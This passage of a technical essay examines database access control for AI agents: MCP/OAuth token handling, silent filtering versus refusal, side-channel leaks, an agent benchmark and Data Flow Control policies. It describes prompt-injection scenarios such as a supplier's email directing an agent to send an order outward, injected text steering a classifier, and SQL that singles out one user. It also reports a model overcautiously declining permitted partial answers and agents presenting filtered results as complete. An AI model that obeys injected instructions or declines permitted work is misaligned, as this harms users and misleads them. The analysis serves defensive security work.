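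Much of this information can come from OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user at another service without the user's password. The program gets a token instead, which lists what it may do in the form of scopes such as `files:read`. The rules for agents' tools are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's revision of 28 July. If the firm put `query_orders` behind an MCP server, the exchange would run as follows:

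1. The harness sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and indicates which authorization server to use and, ideally, which scopes the request needs.
2. The harness opens a browser page, where A logs in and approves the access.
3. The authorization server issues a token meant for this MCP server.
4. The harness attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks each time that the token is valid and was issued for it.

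None of these steps needs to involve the model. As long as the harness keeps the token out of the prompt and away from the agent's shell, an injected instruction can't change whose token it is.

The MCP server must then pass A's identity to the database. It may not forward the token it received, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for any downstream service. Oracle has added a method that follows this rule, in which its hosted MCP service exchanges the user's token for another issued on that user's behalf, and the database applies its policies to that user. A policy can then read the database account, the user, the user's roles and the name of the client program, according to Oracle A-Team's *End-to-End Identity Propagation for Oracle Database Tools MCP Server*.

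| Fact | In the example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| User | customer A | the login token |
| Agent | the support agent, not the website | the client name that goes with the token |
| Delegated rights | read orders, send email | scopes |
| Task | explain a supplier's email | none of these mechanisms |

The gap in the last row matters because scopes are broad and tend to accumulate. When a token lacks a scope, the server can ask for it. Under the MCP rules, the client should then request the new scope together with all those it requested before, so that the user doesn't have to approve the same thing repeatedly. But if A allows the agent to send email for one task, the agent normally still has that right during the next. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that agents may continue working long after the user's initial interaction, using refresh tokens to renew their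 access. Tabata also observes that the revision applies established OAuth practice rather than a new model of authorization. OAuth was designed for programs whose behaviour their developers had fixed in advance, so "may send email" was a reasonable summary of what the program would do, whereas an agent with that scope may send anything to anyone.

Authorization is also optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's own machine takes its credentials from its environment, often a password in a settings file, as the support agent does with `web_app`. Schneider argues in *Why MCP security is different* that an MCP server cannot tell which user started a request. This is accurate for a server that skips the July rules or uses a single service credential for everybody, but it overstates the problem for one that follows the rules with a token issued for each user. If the server uses a database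 role exempt from row policies, as in the Supabase case, those policies don't restrict the request even when the server knows who the user is.

Trusted identity therefore carries over from databases to agents only if software outside the model attaches the credential and nothing the model writes can replace it. An email then cannot make A's agent act as B. Cockroach Labs acknowledges that instructions hidden in a tenant's own records still run with that tenant's permissions. If A asks the agent to send order 3 to A's accountant, the request carries A's token, the agent's name and the scope for sending email. It carries the same credentials if the supplier's email tells the agent to send order 3 to the supplier. A rule forbidding all outside addresses, like the Cedar rule for `send_email`, would also block the email to the accountant. To allow that email and refuse the one to the supplier,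 a check would need information about whether the address came from A or from the supplier's email.

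## What a restricted answer tells the requester

Suppose customer A asks the hosting firm's support agent about total sales, and the model writes `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM orders`. The row policies limit the query to A's orders, so the engine returns 200, although the firm's total is 800. The answer is right if A wanted its own spending, but wrong if A wanted the firm's sales. In either case, the engine returns a single number with no sign that it left out three rows.

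Customer B has a worse problem, because `amount_cap` hides B's order 6. When B asks for its total, the engine returns 100 instead of 600. If B asks whether order 6 went through, the query returns no rows, as it would if the order had never existed. The agent may then advise B to place the order again.

With silent filtering, the engine answers from the permitted rows only, without indicating that it left others out. The alternative is refusal, which returns an error if the permitted rows can't answer the query in full. PostgreSQL filters reads but refuses forbidden writes.

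### The Truman model and its rival

Database researchers call silent filtering the Truman model, after the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero mistakes a stage set for the real world. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2015) divides access control mechanisms into Truman mechanisms, which change a query's result to fit the policy, and non-Truman mechanisms, which accept or reject a query but never change its result. Blockaid is non-Truman because it either forwards a web application's query unchanged or blocks it.

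Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, proposed a model in which an administrator defines authorization views, stored queries that describe what a user may see. Users still query the real tables, but the engine rejects any query that the user's views don't contain enough information to answer. Byun illustrates the problem they wanted to avoid with a student who asks for the average grade and gets the average of only her own grades.

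For customer A, the authorization view would contain the orders with `tenant = 'A'` and an amount of at most 400. The two models then treat A's queries differently:

| Query for the sum of `amount` in `orders` | Filtering | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| no condition | 200 | error |
| `WHERE tenant = 'A'` | 200 | error |
| `WHERE tenant = 'A' AND amount <= 400` | 200 | 200 |

The database returns an error for `WHERE tenant = 'A'` even though A has no order above 400, because A could have one and the view would not show it. A query *Q* is unconditionally valid only if there is another query, *Q*′, that uses only the authorization views and gives the same result as *Q* in every possible state of the database. When the database refuses invalid queries, the 200 that A's agent eventually gets is the right answer to the query as written, but the agent has to know the policy well enough to write its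 limits into the query.

Some queries can be answered only when the database holds certain data. Zhang and Mendelzon (2005), in *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment*, give the example of a company whose employees may see progress reports for the projects they work on. Employee 88 wants to know who has reported on both XP1 and XP2. No rewriting that uses only the employee's view works in every database state, because in some states employee 88 works on neither project. But if the view contains reports on both, employee 88 must work on both, and the view holds everything the answer needs. A query is conditionally valid if such a rewriting gives the same result as the original query in every state that would leave this user's view unchanged. If employee 88 works only on XP2, the engine rejects the same query. The test depends only on what the employee can already see, so a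 rejection reveals nothing about hidden rows.

Deciding conditional validity takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Mendelzon studied conjunctive queries, which join tables and test for equality but have no totals, negation or OR. The decision depends on the simpler problem of whether one query's result always lies inside another's. For conjunctive queries, this problem is NP-complete, which means a proposed proof is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. When the comparison covers only the database states that match the user's view contents, the problem becomes Π₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Zhang and Mendelzon's method expands the query into a union of queries, and the number of queries in the union can grow exponentially with the size of the original query and of the view contents.

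Rizvi and colleagues proposed a set of inference rules that an existing query optimiser could apply. Zhang and Mendelzon describe the rules as incomplete, so an engine that relied on them would sometimes reject a query it could have answered in full. Oracle, Microsoft and PostgreSQL all chose silent filtering for reads, probably because it needs no such test and old applications keep running under it.

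### Sound, secure and maximum

In 2007 Wang, Yu and colleagues, in *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases*, asked what would make a restricted answer correct. Let *D* be the state of the database, *P* the policy for this request and *Q* the query. *Full*(*D*, *Q*) is the answer without any policy, and *Ans*(*D*, *P*, *Q*) is the answer under the policy. *R*₁ ⊑ *R*₂ means that every row of *R*₁ matches some row of *R*₂ in every cell except those that *R*₁ marks as unauthorized. *D* ≡ₚ *D*′ means that the two states can differ only in what *P* hides.

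A system is sound if it never returns wrong information. For every *P*, *Q* and *D*,

*Ans*(*D*, *P*, *Q*) ⊑ *Full*(*D*, *Q*)

It is secure if its answers don't depend on hidden information. For every *P*, *Q*, *D* and *D*′,

*D* ≡ₚ *D*′ → *Ans*(*D*, *P*, *Q*) = *Ans*(*D*′, *P*, *Q*)

It is maximum if it returns as much as soundness and security allow. For every *D*, *P* and *Q*, and every possible answer *R*,

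if *R* ⊑ *Full*(*D*′, *Q*) for all *D*′ with *D* ≡ₚ *D*′, then *R* ⊑ *Ans*(*D*, *P*, *Q*)

Without the maximum criterion, an engine that always returned an empty table would pass.

By these definitions, silent filtering of rows is secure but not sound. It is sound for a plain list of orders, because a shorter list of true rows is still true. It fails when the answer depends on the rows that aren't there. A's total of 200 is one case. For another, suppose the agent looks for orders above the average amount:

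`SELECT id FROM orders WHERE amount > (SELECT AVG(amount) FROM orders)`

The average of all six orders is 133.33, and only order 6 exceeds it. The average of A's three orders is 66.67, so under the policy the query returns order 3, which is not above the average of all six.

Hiding single cells causes the same trouble. Wang and colleagues use this table of customers:

| Customer | Phone number | Age |
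|---|---|---|
| Linda | 111-1111 | 32 |
| Mary | 222-2222 | 29 |
| Nick | 333-3333 (hidden) | 34 (hidden) |
| Jack | 444-4444 | 21 |
| Mary (a second one) | 555-5555 (hidden) | 30 |

A query takes the names and phone numbers of all customers and uses SQL's MINUS to remove those of customers aged 25 or over. The correct answer is Jack. An earlier design by LeFevre and colleagues replaces each hidden cell with a null and then runs the query as usual. The first list then contains all five customers, with nulls for the hidden phone numbers. The second contains Linda and both Marys but not Nick, because his age is hidden and comparing null with 25 never yields true. The query therefore returns Jack and Nick, which wrongly implies that Nick, who is 34, is under 25. Wang and colleagues found similar errors in Oracle's column-level rules.

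When a query subtracts one list from another, the repair limits the first list to rows that definitely qualify and subtracts every row that might belong in the second. Nick might be 25 or over, so the engine subtracts him and returns only Jack. If the user then asks directly for customers aged 25 or over, Nick is missing from that answer too, whatever his age. The user learns only that Nick's age is hidden. Somebody who assumes that every customer must appear in one of the two answers will still draw a false conclusion, although every row in both answers is correct.

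The maximum criterion is more of an ideal than something an engine can always meet. Suppose a query selects the names of customers who are either over 30 or at most 30. Nick qualifies whatever his age, so an engine could return his name without revealing anything about his age, but only if it recognises that the condition is always true. Wang and colleagues point out that if conditions may multiply whole numbers and test for equality, recognising this can be undecidable, meaning no program gets it right in every case.

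### Several answers put together

A user who can't get a secret from one query may try to assemble it from twenty, or compare notes with a colleague. Wang and colleagues prove that a system that is secure against single queries is also secure against this. Take any number of users and queries, and two states *D* and *D*′ that are equivalent under every one of the users' policies. Then for any computable function *f*,

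*f*(*Ans*(*D*, *P*₁, *Q*₁), …, *Ans*(*D*, *P*ₙ, *Q*ₙ)) = *f*(*Ans*(*D*′, *P*₁, *Q*₁), …, *Ans*(*D*′, *P*ₙ, *Q*ₙ))

If each single query is secure, its answer is the same in both states, so any function of those answers is also the same. Colluding users can therefore pool what each of them may see, but they learn nothing more.

The theorem protects only what the policy treats as hidden, and a policy can permit facts that together reveal a secret. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of AI systems that analyse databases, warns that individually legitimate queries may together disclose something that no single query would. This warning is consistent with the theorem.

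Averages are the classic example. Stonebraker and Wong considered four rules for users who want an average that covers rows they may not read:

| Rule | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Allow all averages | The average salary of employees named Smith is Smith's salary |
| Allow averages over a minimum number of rows | Two averages can reveal one salary by subtraction |
| Allow averages only over the whole table | Equivalent queries can give different answers |
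| Average only the permitted rows | The user gets a different average from the one requested |

Suppose a user may see average salaries only for groups of at least three people. In one employee table, four people come at or after Evans in the alphabet: Evans, Harding, Jones and Smith. Their average salary is 19,750, and the average for the three after Evans is 21,666.67. The four salaries add up to 4 × 19,750 = 79,000 and the three to 3 × 21,666.67 = 65,000, so Evans earns 14,000. Raising the minimum group size doesn't help much in a large table, since the user can do the same calculation with averages over 1,000 and 999 people.

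INGRES offered only the whole-table rule and the permitted-rows rule, because blocking subtraction would have meant monitoring each user's series of queries. Suppose Adams may see only the toy department and, under the whole-table rule, asks for the average salary. He gets 18,500, the true figure for the company. He then adds a condition that holds for everybody, that the name comes after "AAAAA". Because the query now has a condition, INGRES restricts it to the toy department and returns 12,500. Stonebraker and Wong accepted this inconsistency in exchange for flexibility.

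Byun's slides describe both surviving rules as free of potential violations. For whole-table averages, that is true only while the table doesn't change. If a seventh employee joins and the average salary falls from 18,500 to 18,000, the total has risen from 111,000 to 126,000, so the new employee earns 15,000. Wang and colleagues exclude changes to the data from their theorem and leave them as an open problem.

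Agents make this kind of leak more likely even without an attacker. An analyst typing queries by hand might compute two overlapping averages in an afternoon, while an agent working through a long report can compute hundreds and put all the results into one prompt.

### Leaks outside the answer

Wang and colleagues' criteria concern the table a query returns, but a requester also notices errors and delays. Suppose A's agent sends a query whose condition divides by `amount - 500`. If the engine evaluated that condition on order 6 before applying the policy, the query would fail with a division by zero, and A would know that somebody has an order for exactly 500. PostgreSQL prevents this by letting only functions marked leakproof run before the policy.

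Equality and the ordinary comparisons are leakproof, but division isn't, because it can raise an error that depends on its inputs. If a query contains only leakproof conditions, the engine can use an index to find the few matching rows and test the policy only on those. Otherwise it may have to test the policy on every row in the table. In *Redundancy and Information Leakage in Fine-Grained Access Control*, Kabra, Ramamurthy and Sudarshan (2006) had already defined criteria for when a query plan that contains unsafe functions is still safe, and built a prototype in SQL Server.

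A leakproof comparison raises no error that reveals hidden data, but the query's running time still can. If a query matches a hidden row, the engine has to test the policy on that row before discarding it, a step it skips when nothing matches. Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison (2023), in *RLS Side Channels*, showed that a user can measure this difference to learn whether a value exists in rows that the policy hides. Their attack worked on PostgreSQL and SQL Server in Amazon's cloud, even from another data centre. They also built a defence that makes lookups on unique keys take the same time whether or not a row exists, with little slowdown. The defence would slow queries badly on columns with repeated values, and they advise against using row-level security there.

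Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, showed that this leak, previously known only to confirm guesses, can expose entire hidden rows. In tests on PostgreSQL 18.1, they reconstructed the rows using range conditions and combinations of conditions, without guessing the contents in advance. They conclude that running the query first and filtering afterwards is a fundamentally flawed design where users can write such rich queries. The tests favoured the attacker in some ways, since the whole database fitted in memory and the connection was direct. Someone who only chats with the hosting firm's agent would struggle to measure such small delays behind a language model's response time, but code that the agent runs in its own shell would not have that difficulty.

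Writes can also reveal hidden rows. PostgreSQL's uniqueness checks ignore row policies, because they must include hidden rows to keep values unique. If `id` is unique in `orders` and A tries to insert an order numbered 4, the attempt fails, and A learns that a hidden order 4 exists. The leak is more serious when the key is sensitive, such as a patient's identity number. Guarnieri and colleagues tested a version in which a user who may add rows to a table but not read it finds out whether Bob is in it by trying to add him. This worked on all six database systems they tried (DB2, Oracle, PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQL Server and Firebird), as did an attack on triggers that run with their owner's privileges. In that attack, an administrator's trigger looks something up in a hidden table and changes a visible one accordingly, and the user reads the result there.

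Guarnieri and colleagues blame the research as well as the vendors, because earlier definitions of security assumed an attacker who only reads. They built a mechanism that provably stops the attacks in their model, which includes inserts, deletions, triggers and permission changes. In a shared table, the firm can also stop the leak through unique keys more simply, by requiring order numbers to be unique only within each tenant. A's insertion can then collide only with A's own orders.

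The statistics a database uses to plan queries can also leak hidden data. PostgreSQL samples each column and keeps statistics that include lists of the most common values. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713* (2025) describes how a user could write an operator that read this sampled data during planning, although a row policy was meant to hide it. The flaw affected tables split into partitions or linked by inheritance. The developers fixed it on 14 August 2025 and rated its severity at only 3.1 out of 10, but fixes in 2017 and 2019 had been meant to prevent the same kind of leak.

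### When the requester is an agent

A person who has used the firm's website for years probably knows that it lists only their own orders. A model has only the text in its prompt, so it may report a filtered figure as complete or act on it as if it were. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests how often this happens. Its 72 tasks cover company acquisitions, compliance audits and security incidents. Each task comes with six invented documents, and in most tasks the agent lacks permission to read one that matters. In one task, the agent has to advise whether a deal involving Westbridge MedTech should proceed. The documents it can read support proceeding with caution, but a memo it can't read describes an uninsured liability that makes stopping the right advice.

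The main measure is the failure rate, the share of incomplete cases in which the agent's answer looks complete and doesn't correctly report what is missing. A script that Tallam wrote to always answer from the visible documents fails 100% of the time by design. Of the five language models tested on the purchase tasks, Claude Haiku failed in 28.6% of incomplete cases (6 of 21) and GPT-4o in one, while Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and a small Llama model never did. None of the five failed on the audit tasks. None of the three Claude models failed on the security incidents, but Haiku was too cautious and declined to answer in 21.4% of the cases where a partial answer would have been allowed.

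These numbers are encouraging, but they don't apply directly to databases. In the Westbridge task, one of the visible documents states that restricted compartments are excluded, so the benchmark tested whether the agent would heed that warning. An agent that gets 200 from `orders` receives no such warning.

The obvious remedy is to add a notice, but the firm has to word it carefully. Tallam gives full marks for a report that names the missing item, an internal annex on liabilities. If the agent works for the other side in a negotiation, the existence of that annex may be most of the secret. Under the security criterion of Wang and colleagues, the notice should be the same in any two states that differ only in hidden data. A fixed sentence attached to every result of `query_orders`, such as "covers this customer's orders of up to 400 only", passes this test because it reveals the policy but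 nothing about the rows. A notice that appears only when the engine has left something out fails because B's agent can infer from it that a large order exists, and a count of the missing rows would reveal even more.

A refusal can also reveal hidden data. Suppose a bank's agent can make transfers, and a rule blocks transfers to accounts under investigation. Anyone who can ask the agent for a transfer can then find out whether an account is under investigation, even if the error message gives no reason. A detailed message helps an uncompromised agent correct its request, but it also helps an agent under prompt injection work out what it can't see. A refusal that depends only on the call itself, such as one triggered by an address that differs from the customer's own, reveals nothing about hidden data, however detailed the message is.

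For most actions, refusal is the only sensible choice because there is no equivalent of a filtered result. Any selection of rows from a table is still a table, but if an agent tries to pay a bill of 2,000 under a limit of 500, paying 500 leaves the bill unpaid. Similarly, removing the second paragraph of an email may change its meaning. An enforcement layer could also drop the action and report success, which would be the Truman model in its purest form. The agent would then tell the customer that the email had been sent when it hadn't.

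Databases already treat most writes this way. PostgreSQL, for example, rejects a whole insert if one of its rows breaks a policy. Deletion is a dangerous exception. Suppose B closes its account and asks the firm to erase its orders. The agent runs `DELETE FROM orders WHERE tenant = 'B'`, and the engine removes orders 4 and 5 and reports that it deleted two rows. Order 6 remains because the cap hid it from the query, but the agent tells B that all its orders are gone.

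A task with several actions is even harder. If a database command fails partway through a transaction, the engine undoes the earlier changes. An agent, however, may send an email promising a refund that the gateway then refuses, and nobody can unsend the email. The gateway would have to check the refund before the agent sends the email, but the agent chooses its steps one at a time and may not have requested the refund by then.

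## From who may read to how data may flow

A row policy tests rows before the query computes anything from them, so it can't refer to the result, as many rules about data do. An American school official may read every pupil's test scores, but the Every Student Succeeds Act requires schools to report them separately by ethnicity, disability and other characteristics, so she may not publish one average for everybody. A hospital may let a physician see customers' profiles and their health records, but forbid combining the two for anyone who hasn't consented. In both cases the person may read every row, but the rule restricts which rows may be combined in a result.

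*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a table of credit card receipts, `Receipts`, and fills another table, `Expenses`, with deductions for a tax return. Nobody may publish a figure based on only one user's receipts. Every expense must come from a real receipt. Because American tax law lets people deduct only half the cost of a meal, the business share of a meal expense may not exceed 50%.

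*Data Flow Control* (2026), a blog post from Columbia's DAPLab, explains why existing database features can't express the meal rule. An access rule would have to hide the receipt, but the agent must read every receipt to find the deductions. A CHECK constraint, a condition that the engine tests on each new row of a table, could cap the business share in `Expenses`, but it can't refer to the category "Meal", which is in `Receipts`. The lab's framework, also called Data Flow Control (DFC), lets a rule refer to the rows used to produce an output.

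### The rows behind an answer

Provenance is a record of which input rows produced an output row, and how the query combined them. Suppose the hosting firm has a `customers` table with one row for A and one for B, both in France. An analyst with access to all orders asks for each country's total, counting only orders of up to 60:

```
SELECT c.country, SUM(o.amount) AS total
FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.tenant = c.tenant
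WHERE o.amount <= 60
GROUP BY c.country
```

JOIN pairs each order with the row of the customer who placed it. Orders 1, 2 and 4 qualify, with amounts of 40, 60 and 30, so the answer is a single row, France with 130. Write *a* and *b* for the two customer rows and *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₄ for the orders. The provenance of the answer is then the polynomial

*a*·*o*₁ + *a*·*o*₂ + *b*·*o*₄

Multiplication means that the query needed both rows together, as in a join, and each product is called a monomial. Addition means that either side alone could have produced the output row, or that both contributed to its value, as in a total.

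Replacing each customer symbol in the polynomial with 1 and each order symbol with the order's amount gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130, the total. Replacing every symbol with 1 gives 3, the number of joined pairs that contribute to the total. The database can therefore compute facts about the contributing rows the same way it computes the answer, and DFC's speed depends on this.

A rule about the polynomial's shape would be unreliable, however. To save work, the engine's planner may add up each customer's orders first and join afterwards. The answer is still 130, but its provenance now has the form

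*a*·(*o*₁ + *o*₂) + *b*·*o*₄

The two polynomials are algebraically equal, but the original contains six symbols and this one contains five. A rule that allowed at most five would refuse or allow the query depending on the planner's choice, which the analyst doesn't control and whoever wrote the rule couldn't have predicted. Summers and Wu therefore multiply out all the brackets and define policies over the resulting bag of monomials, a collection in which the same item may appear more than once. Both forms give the bag *a*·*o*₁, *a*·*o*₂, *b*·*o*₄.

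FlowGuard, the earlier version that Summers and colleagues presented in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, used a set of monomials instead of a bag. This matters when a combination occurs twice. If a query lists order 1 twice and adds up the amounts, the bag contains *o*₁ twice and the set contains it once. A rule about the number of different customers gives the same result either way, but a rule about the total of the contributing amounts may not.

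### The form of a policy

In its basic form, a DFC policy has three parts:

*P* = (*S*, *B*, *F*)

*S* is the set of source tables, *B* is a condition on the monomials, and *F* determines what happens to an output row that fails the condition. Let *M*(*o*) be the bag of monomials for output row *o*. When a query arrives, the policy works as follows:

1. If the query doesn't read every table in *S*, the policy doesn't apply.
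2. Otherwise, *B* is tested on *M*(*o*) for each output row *o*.
3. If *B* is true, *o* stays in the answer. If *B* is false, *F*(*o*) replaces it, or the row disappears if *F*(*o*) is the empty value ⊥.

The answer is therefore

{*o* | *B*(*M*(*o*))} ∪ {*F*(*o*) | ¬*B*(*M*(*o*)) and *F*(*o*) ≠ ⊥}

A policy applies only to queries that read all of its source tables, so it can forbid combining them. A financial firm may let an analyst use its advisory data and its trading data separately but not together, to prevent insider trading. A policy with both tables as sources doesn't affect queries that read only one.

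If several policies apply, an output row must satisfy all of them, so every DFC policy is what PostgreSQL calls restrictive. A query that no policy covers returns its full answer, so DFC has no default deny. It needs ordinary permissions and row policies underneath to decide who may read the tables.

Summers and Wu's policy language is called PGN, for Provenance Guard Notation. Its clauses extend the basic form:

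| Clause | Function |
|---|---|
| SOURCE | names the tables whose rows the rule is about |
| REQUIRED | placed before a source, makes every write to the sink draw on at least one row of that table |
| SINK | limits the rule to inserts and updates on one table |
| DIMENSION | names other tables that the condition may consult, such as a list of user roles |
| CONSTRAINT | gives the condition, which may contain counts, sums and other aggregates |
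| ON FAIL | REMOVE drops the output row, KILL cancels the query, and a custom function can do something else, such as correct the row |

The school rule shows how compact this is. In FlowGuard, it counted the different ethnicities behind each output row and cancelled the query unless there was exactly one. The same rule in PGN is:

```
SOURCE students
CONSTRAINT UNIQUE students.ethnicity
ON FAIL KILL
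```

A policy can also name the same table as both source and sink, which lets it compare a row's old value with its new one. Workflow rules require this comparison, and PostgreSQL's row policies can't make it.

### Three rules for a tax agent

The privacy rule, slightly simplified, is:

```
SOURCE Receipts
DIMENSION Roles
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT Receipts.uid) > 1
  OR (Roles.userid = CURRENT_USER AND Roles.is_superuser)
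ON FAIL REMOVE
```

The rule allows an average over the receipts of 40 users, but it removes every row from a list of individual receipts because each row comes from one user. The exemption for superusers depends on a trusted identity, just as row policies do. In Summers and Wu's walk-through, the agent inherits a superuser's role, so the rule doesn't restrict it.

The rule also counts contributors without considering how much each one contributes. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) points out that these polynomials don't record how a query aggregated its rows. `SELECT MAX(cost) FROM Receipts` has every receipt in its provenance and passes the rule, yet the result is the cost of one person's receipt. A query can even single out a chosen user:

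`SELECT SUM(CASE WHEN uid = 7 THEN cost ELSE 0 END) FROM Receipts`

Every receipt contributes to this sum, most of them as zeros, so the query satisfies the rule and returns exactly what user 7 spent. The rule works well against an analyst who forgets that a group is small, but it offers little protection against a prompt-injected agent that writes its own SQL, unless the administrator also restricts which expressions a query may contain.

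Removing rows also has a drawback, because a missing row can reveal something about hidden data. If a report on spending by town omits a town that the reader knows has users, the reader can infer that the town has only one user. Such a report fails the security criterion of Wang and colleagues.

The grounding rule requires every expense to come from a receipt:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED Receipts SINK Expenses
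CONSTRAINT Expenses.id = Receipts.id
ON FAIL KILL
```

An agent might invent an expense for a Porsche and insert it with typed-in values. That command doesn't read `Receipts`, so without the word REQUIRED the policy wouldn't apply and the insert would succeed. REQUIRED makes the engine cancel the command. PGN also requires a column that appears without an aggregate to have a single value, so an expense that merges two receipts fails too.

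Summers and Wu list three ways for an agent to get an expense wrong: inventing it, copying the wrong columns from a receipt, and mixing columns from different receipts. DFC policies can prevent all three, as they argue, but the rule above compares only the `id`. An agent could read receipt 3 and insert an expense with the correct `id` but a cost of 900 instead of 90. To prevent this, the policy writer must add `Expenses.cost = Receipts.cost`, or a looser limit if costs may legitimately change.

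The meal rule is:

```
SOURCE Receipts SINK Expenses
CONSTRAINT Receipts.cat != 'Meal'
  OR Expenses.biz_use <= 0.5
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

In the worked example, the agent turns receipt 3, a meal, into an expense with a business share above 50%. The new row's provenance is the single monomial *r*₃. The row passes the grounding rule because the numbers match, but it fails the meal rule, so it never reaches `Expenses`. According to DAPLab, the agent also receives a warning, so it need not assume the expense was recorded.

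A trigger could enforce much of this by looking up the receipt with the same number whenever somebody inserts an expense, so provenance adds little for simple copying. It adds more for totals, which have no single receipt to look up. A view could offer only totals that cover at least two users, but without provenance the administrator would have to write a separate view for every statistic that somebody might want.

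Receipt categories are often messy, and the meal rule misses a dinner labelled "Restaurant". PGN therefore lets a condition call a language model. But the example that Summers and Wu print accepts an expense if its business share is at most 50% or if the model answers "Y" when asked whether the receipt is for a meal. This is backwards, because it allows full deductions only for meals. The condition should test for "N" instead. Passant, the software that enforces PGN, would apply the printed version to every insert.

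Even a correctly written condition of this kind is only as reliable as the model's answer, as with AgentCore's classifier scores. The checks on data flow remain deterministic, as Summers and colleagues note in *Environment Steering*. The model also reads text that users wrote, so a category could contain an injected instruction to answer "N". Using the model in advance is safer. For a rule against using race or religion in credit decisions, Summers and Wu propose that a model periodically examine the database for columns that reveal such attributes and list them in a table. The policy then only has to look up columns in the table, which people can also check and correct.

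### Rewriting the query

The obvious way to enforce such policies is to record the provenance of every answer and check it afterwards. Summers and Wu compare two methods of recording it. The logical method, used by Perm, rewrites the query so that each output row appears once for every monomial, with the contributing rows attached. The physical method, used by SmokedDuck, changes the database engine to record the positions of the contributing rows.

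Suppose the hosting firm requires every total to rest on orders from at least two customers. The logical method turns the analyst's one-row answer into three rows:

| country | total | tenant | order |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 130 | A | 1 |
| France | 130 | A | 2 |
| France | 130 | B | 4 |

Another query groups these rows again, counts two tenants and returns France. This is harmless for three orders, but a total over ten million orders would produce ten million rows.

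Passant avoids this by rewriting the query before it runs, as INGRES did. INGRES added a condition on the rows going into a query, whereas Passant adds a test on the rows coming out. It has two methods. Partial-Push still goes back to the source tables after computing the answer, but it summarises them before joining them to the answer, so the join produces far fewer rows. Full-Push computes the figure that the policy needs while the query is running. For the analyst's query, the result is equivalent to:

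```
SELECT country, total FROM (
  SELECT c.country, SUM(o.amount) AS total,
         COUNT(DISTINCT o.tenant) AS n
  FROM customers c JOIN orders o ON o.tenant = c.tenant
  WHERE o.amount <= 60
  GROUP BY c.country) AS q
WHERE n > 1
```

The engine reads each order once and keeps a count, *n*, beside the total. France has *n* = 2, so the analyst gets 130. If the analyst asked for orders between 40 and 60, only A's orders 1 and 2 would qualify, so *n* would be 1 and the answer would omit France.

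A query may also group its rows in several stages, such as by customer and then by country. Full-Push then has to carry the policy's figure through each stage, following the algebra of the polynomials. Suppose the rule requires at least three orders behind every total, and customer A has two orders while customer B, in the same country, has one. Passant attaches the value 1 to every order and every customer, multiplies the values when rows join, and adds them when rows merge into a group. The customer stage gives 2 for A and 1 for B. The join multiplies each by 1, and the country stage adds them to get 3, so the total passes. To count distinct customers, Passant attaches sets instead of numbers and merges them, so {A} and {B} become {A, B}.

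This works for counts, sums, averages and similar figures, which the engine can compute from partial results. Some conditions can't be split that way. If *x* and *y* come from different tables, the sum of *x* + *y* over all joined rows can be computed from separate sums, but the largest *x* + *y* can't be found from separate maximums. For such a condition, Passant uses one of the slower methods until both columns are available in the query.

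### Speed and accuracy

Summers and Wu tested Passant on TPC-H, a standard set of business queries for comparing databases. They used all its monotonic queries, roughly those without negation, and enforced one policy on a large table of order lines. The policy required the largest contributing quantity to be at least 1, which was always true. They chose a policy that removes no rows because removing rows early can save the engine work, so this should be the case where enforcement adds the most work.

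On the database engine DuckDB, Full-Push added less than 10% to the running time of every query except Q4. Q4 uses EXISTS, which lets the engine stop at the first matching row. Every enforcement method has to replace EXISTS with a slower full join to see all the contributors. DAPLab gives a typical figure for a different query, whose running time rose from 100 to 100.11 milliseconds.

Recording provenance slowed queries far more. The logical method slowed Q7 and Q9 by between 2,000% and 75,000%, at which rate a 100-millisecond query would take between 2 and 75 seconds. The physical method slowed Q1 and Q6, which condense many rows into a few, by 300% to 700%.

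The result held on five engines: DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. With Full-Push, queries ran slightly faster on average than with no policy. Since a check only adds work, the rewriting probably led some engines to choose better plans, and the overhead seems to have been too small to notice. Partial-Push was better only when a policy used many columns and the query produced large intermediate tables, because the extra columns then slowed down every step.

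A large service might let each user set a personal rule, which could mean millions of policies. Passant can merge policies that follow simple templates. If every user chooses a number *K* and requires more than *K* people behind any published figure, only the largest *K* matters. In the test, a million such policies took no longer to enforce than one. But the most cautious user then sets the limit for everybody, and a user who chose an enormous *K* could block every figure. A more sensible rule would be "if my data is used, mix it with that of *K* others", which wouldn't affect figures that leave that person out. Summers and Wu exclude this rule from the fast method because enforcing many such rules can be NP-hard.

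All these tests measured speed, using policies much simpler than the tax rules. For accuracy, the group compared DFC with language models acting as judges:

| Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge updates against a three-state workflow | GPT-5.2 | all correct |
| Judge queries against simple limits, such as an average quantity of at most 30 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 | F1 score of 0.4 |
| Judge inserts against the meal rule | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | at most 50% correct |

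In the workflow test, 1,000 items started in state A. An item could move from A to B, and from B either back to A or on to C, where it had to stay. Of 1,000 attempted updates, 30% were illegal. Both DFC and GPT-5.2 stopped every illegal update and allowed every legal one, but DFC was about a hundred times faster.

The model's success here helps interpret its failure on the other tasks. The workflow fits in a short prompt, and the model could presumably judge each update from its text. On the simple limits, *Agentic Data Environments* reports an F1 score of 0.4. A perfect score is 1, and missing most violations or raising many false alarms lowers it. Those models received the query and the first 100 rows of its result, but the limits applied to the rows used to compute the result. On the meal rule, DAPLab gave the models the rule and ten queries with their results. Five of the queries broke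 the rule, so GPT-5.5 reached 50% accuracy by rejecting all ten.

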